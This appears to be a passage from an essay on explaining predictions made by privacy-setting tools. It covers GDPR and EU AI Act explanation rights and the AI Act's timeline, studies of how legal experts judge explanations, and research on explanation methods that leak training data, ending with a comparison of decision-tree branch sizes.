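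The right applies to decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A suggested setting that the user reviews probably doesn't qualify, because the user makes the decision. A tool that applies its predictions without asking is a less clear case. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, says an effect can be significant if it changes a person's choices or lasts a long time, which might be true of a tool that shares somebody's health data for years. But lawyers have traditionally held that advertising based on personal profiles usually has no significant effect, and many privacy settings concern such advertising. A provider that falls outside this rule must still handle personal data fairly and transparently.

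Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is easier to rule out. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that an organisation makes using a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but it doesn't include tools that help people choose their own privacy settings.

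The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. An amendment adopted that summer, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays the classification rules and main requirements for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, but it does not delay the chapter containing Article 86. On a plain reading, the right in Article 86 has existed since August 2026 but may have little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

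Even where the law requires an explanation, existing methods may not satisfy it. State and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including Shapley values and counterfactual-style comparisons. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights, such as by contesting the decision. This small study reports opinions about credit decisions and doesn't settle what the law requires. But if people who work on AI and law struggle with these explanations, someone trying to sign up for a service will probably find them no easier.

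### What an explanation can reveal about other people

A setting predictor is trained on people's privacy preferences, sometimes along with their age, gender and type of phone. Explaining its predictions could expose this data. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, tested seven common explanation methods for this risk, including SHAP, counterfactuals and examples of similar people. All seven sometimes let an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and four also let an attacker recover whole or partial records. How well the attacks worked depended on the model and the dataset.

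These results may not apply to every explanation, because Müssener and colleagues deliberately chose methods whose output contains at least one original value from the training data. For instance, their counterfactuals had to be real training cases, which developers often prefer because they are realistic. A privacy tool with five questions can search invented combinations of answers instead, running the model on each to check it. That avoids showing anyone's record, though the model's outputs can still reveal some information about the people in its training data.

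An interpretable model does not remove the risk. Müssener and colleagues included decision trees among the models they attacked. Löbner and colleagues show each user only one path through the decision tree, partly because showing the whole tree would make training data easier to recover. This offers limited protection if people can restart the questionnaire and collect other paths. It also prevents outsiders from inspecting the whole model, which is one of the main reasons to use an interpretable model.

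The harm depends on where the data came from. The fact that somebody took part in a general survey reveals little, but it is worse for someone to learn how a named customer answered questions about sharing health or location data. A provider that trains its predictor on its own users' settings would hold that information.

Branches that contain few people reveal the most about each of them. Löbner and colleagues' final tree allows a branch to end with as few as four people from the training and pruning data. If all four have the same attitude to privacy, anyone who knows that a particular person is among them also learns that person's attitude. The smaller tree required at least 50 people at the end of each branch, so each displayed probability would reveal much less about any one of them. The researchers compared the two trees only on accuracy and readability, but protecting the people in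 the data is another good reason to choose the smaller tree for a tool trained on private preferences.
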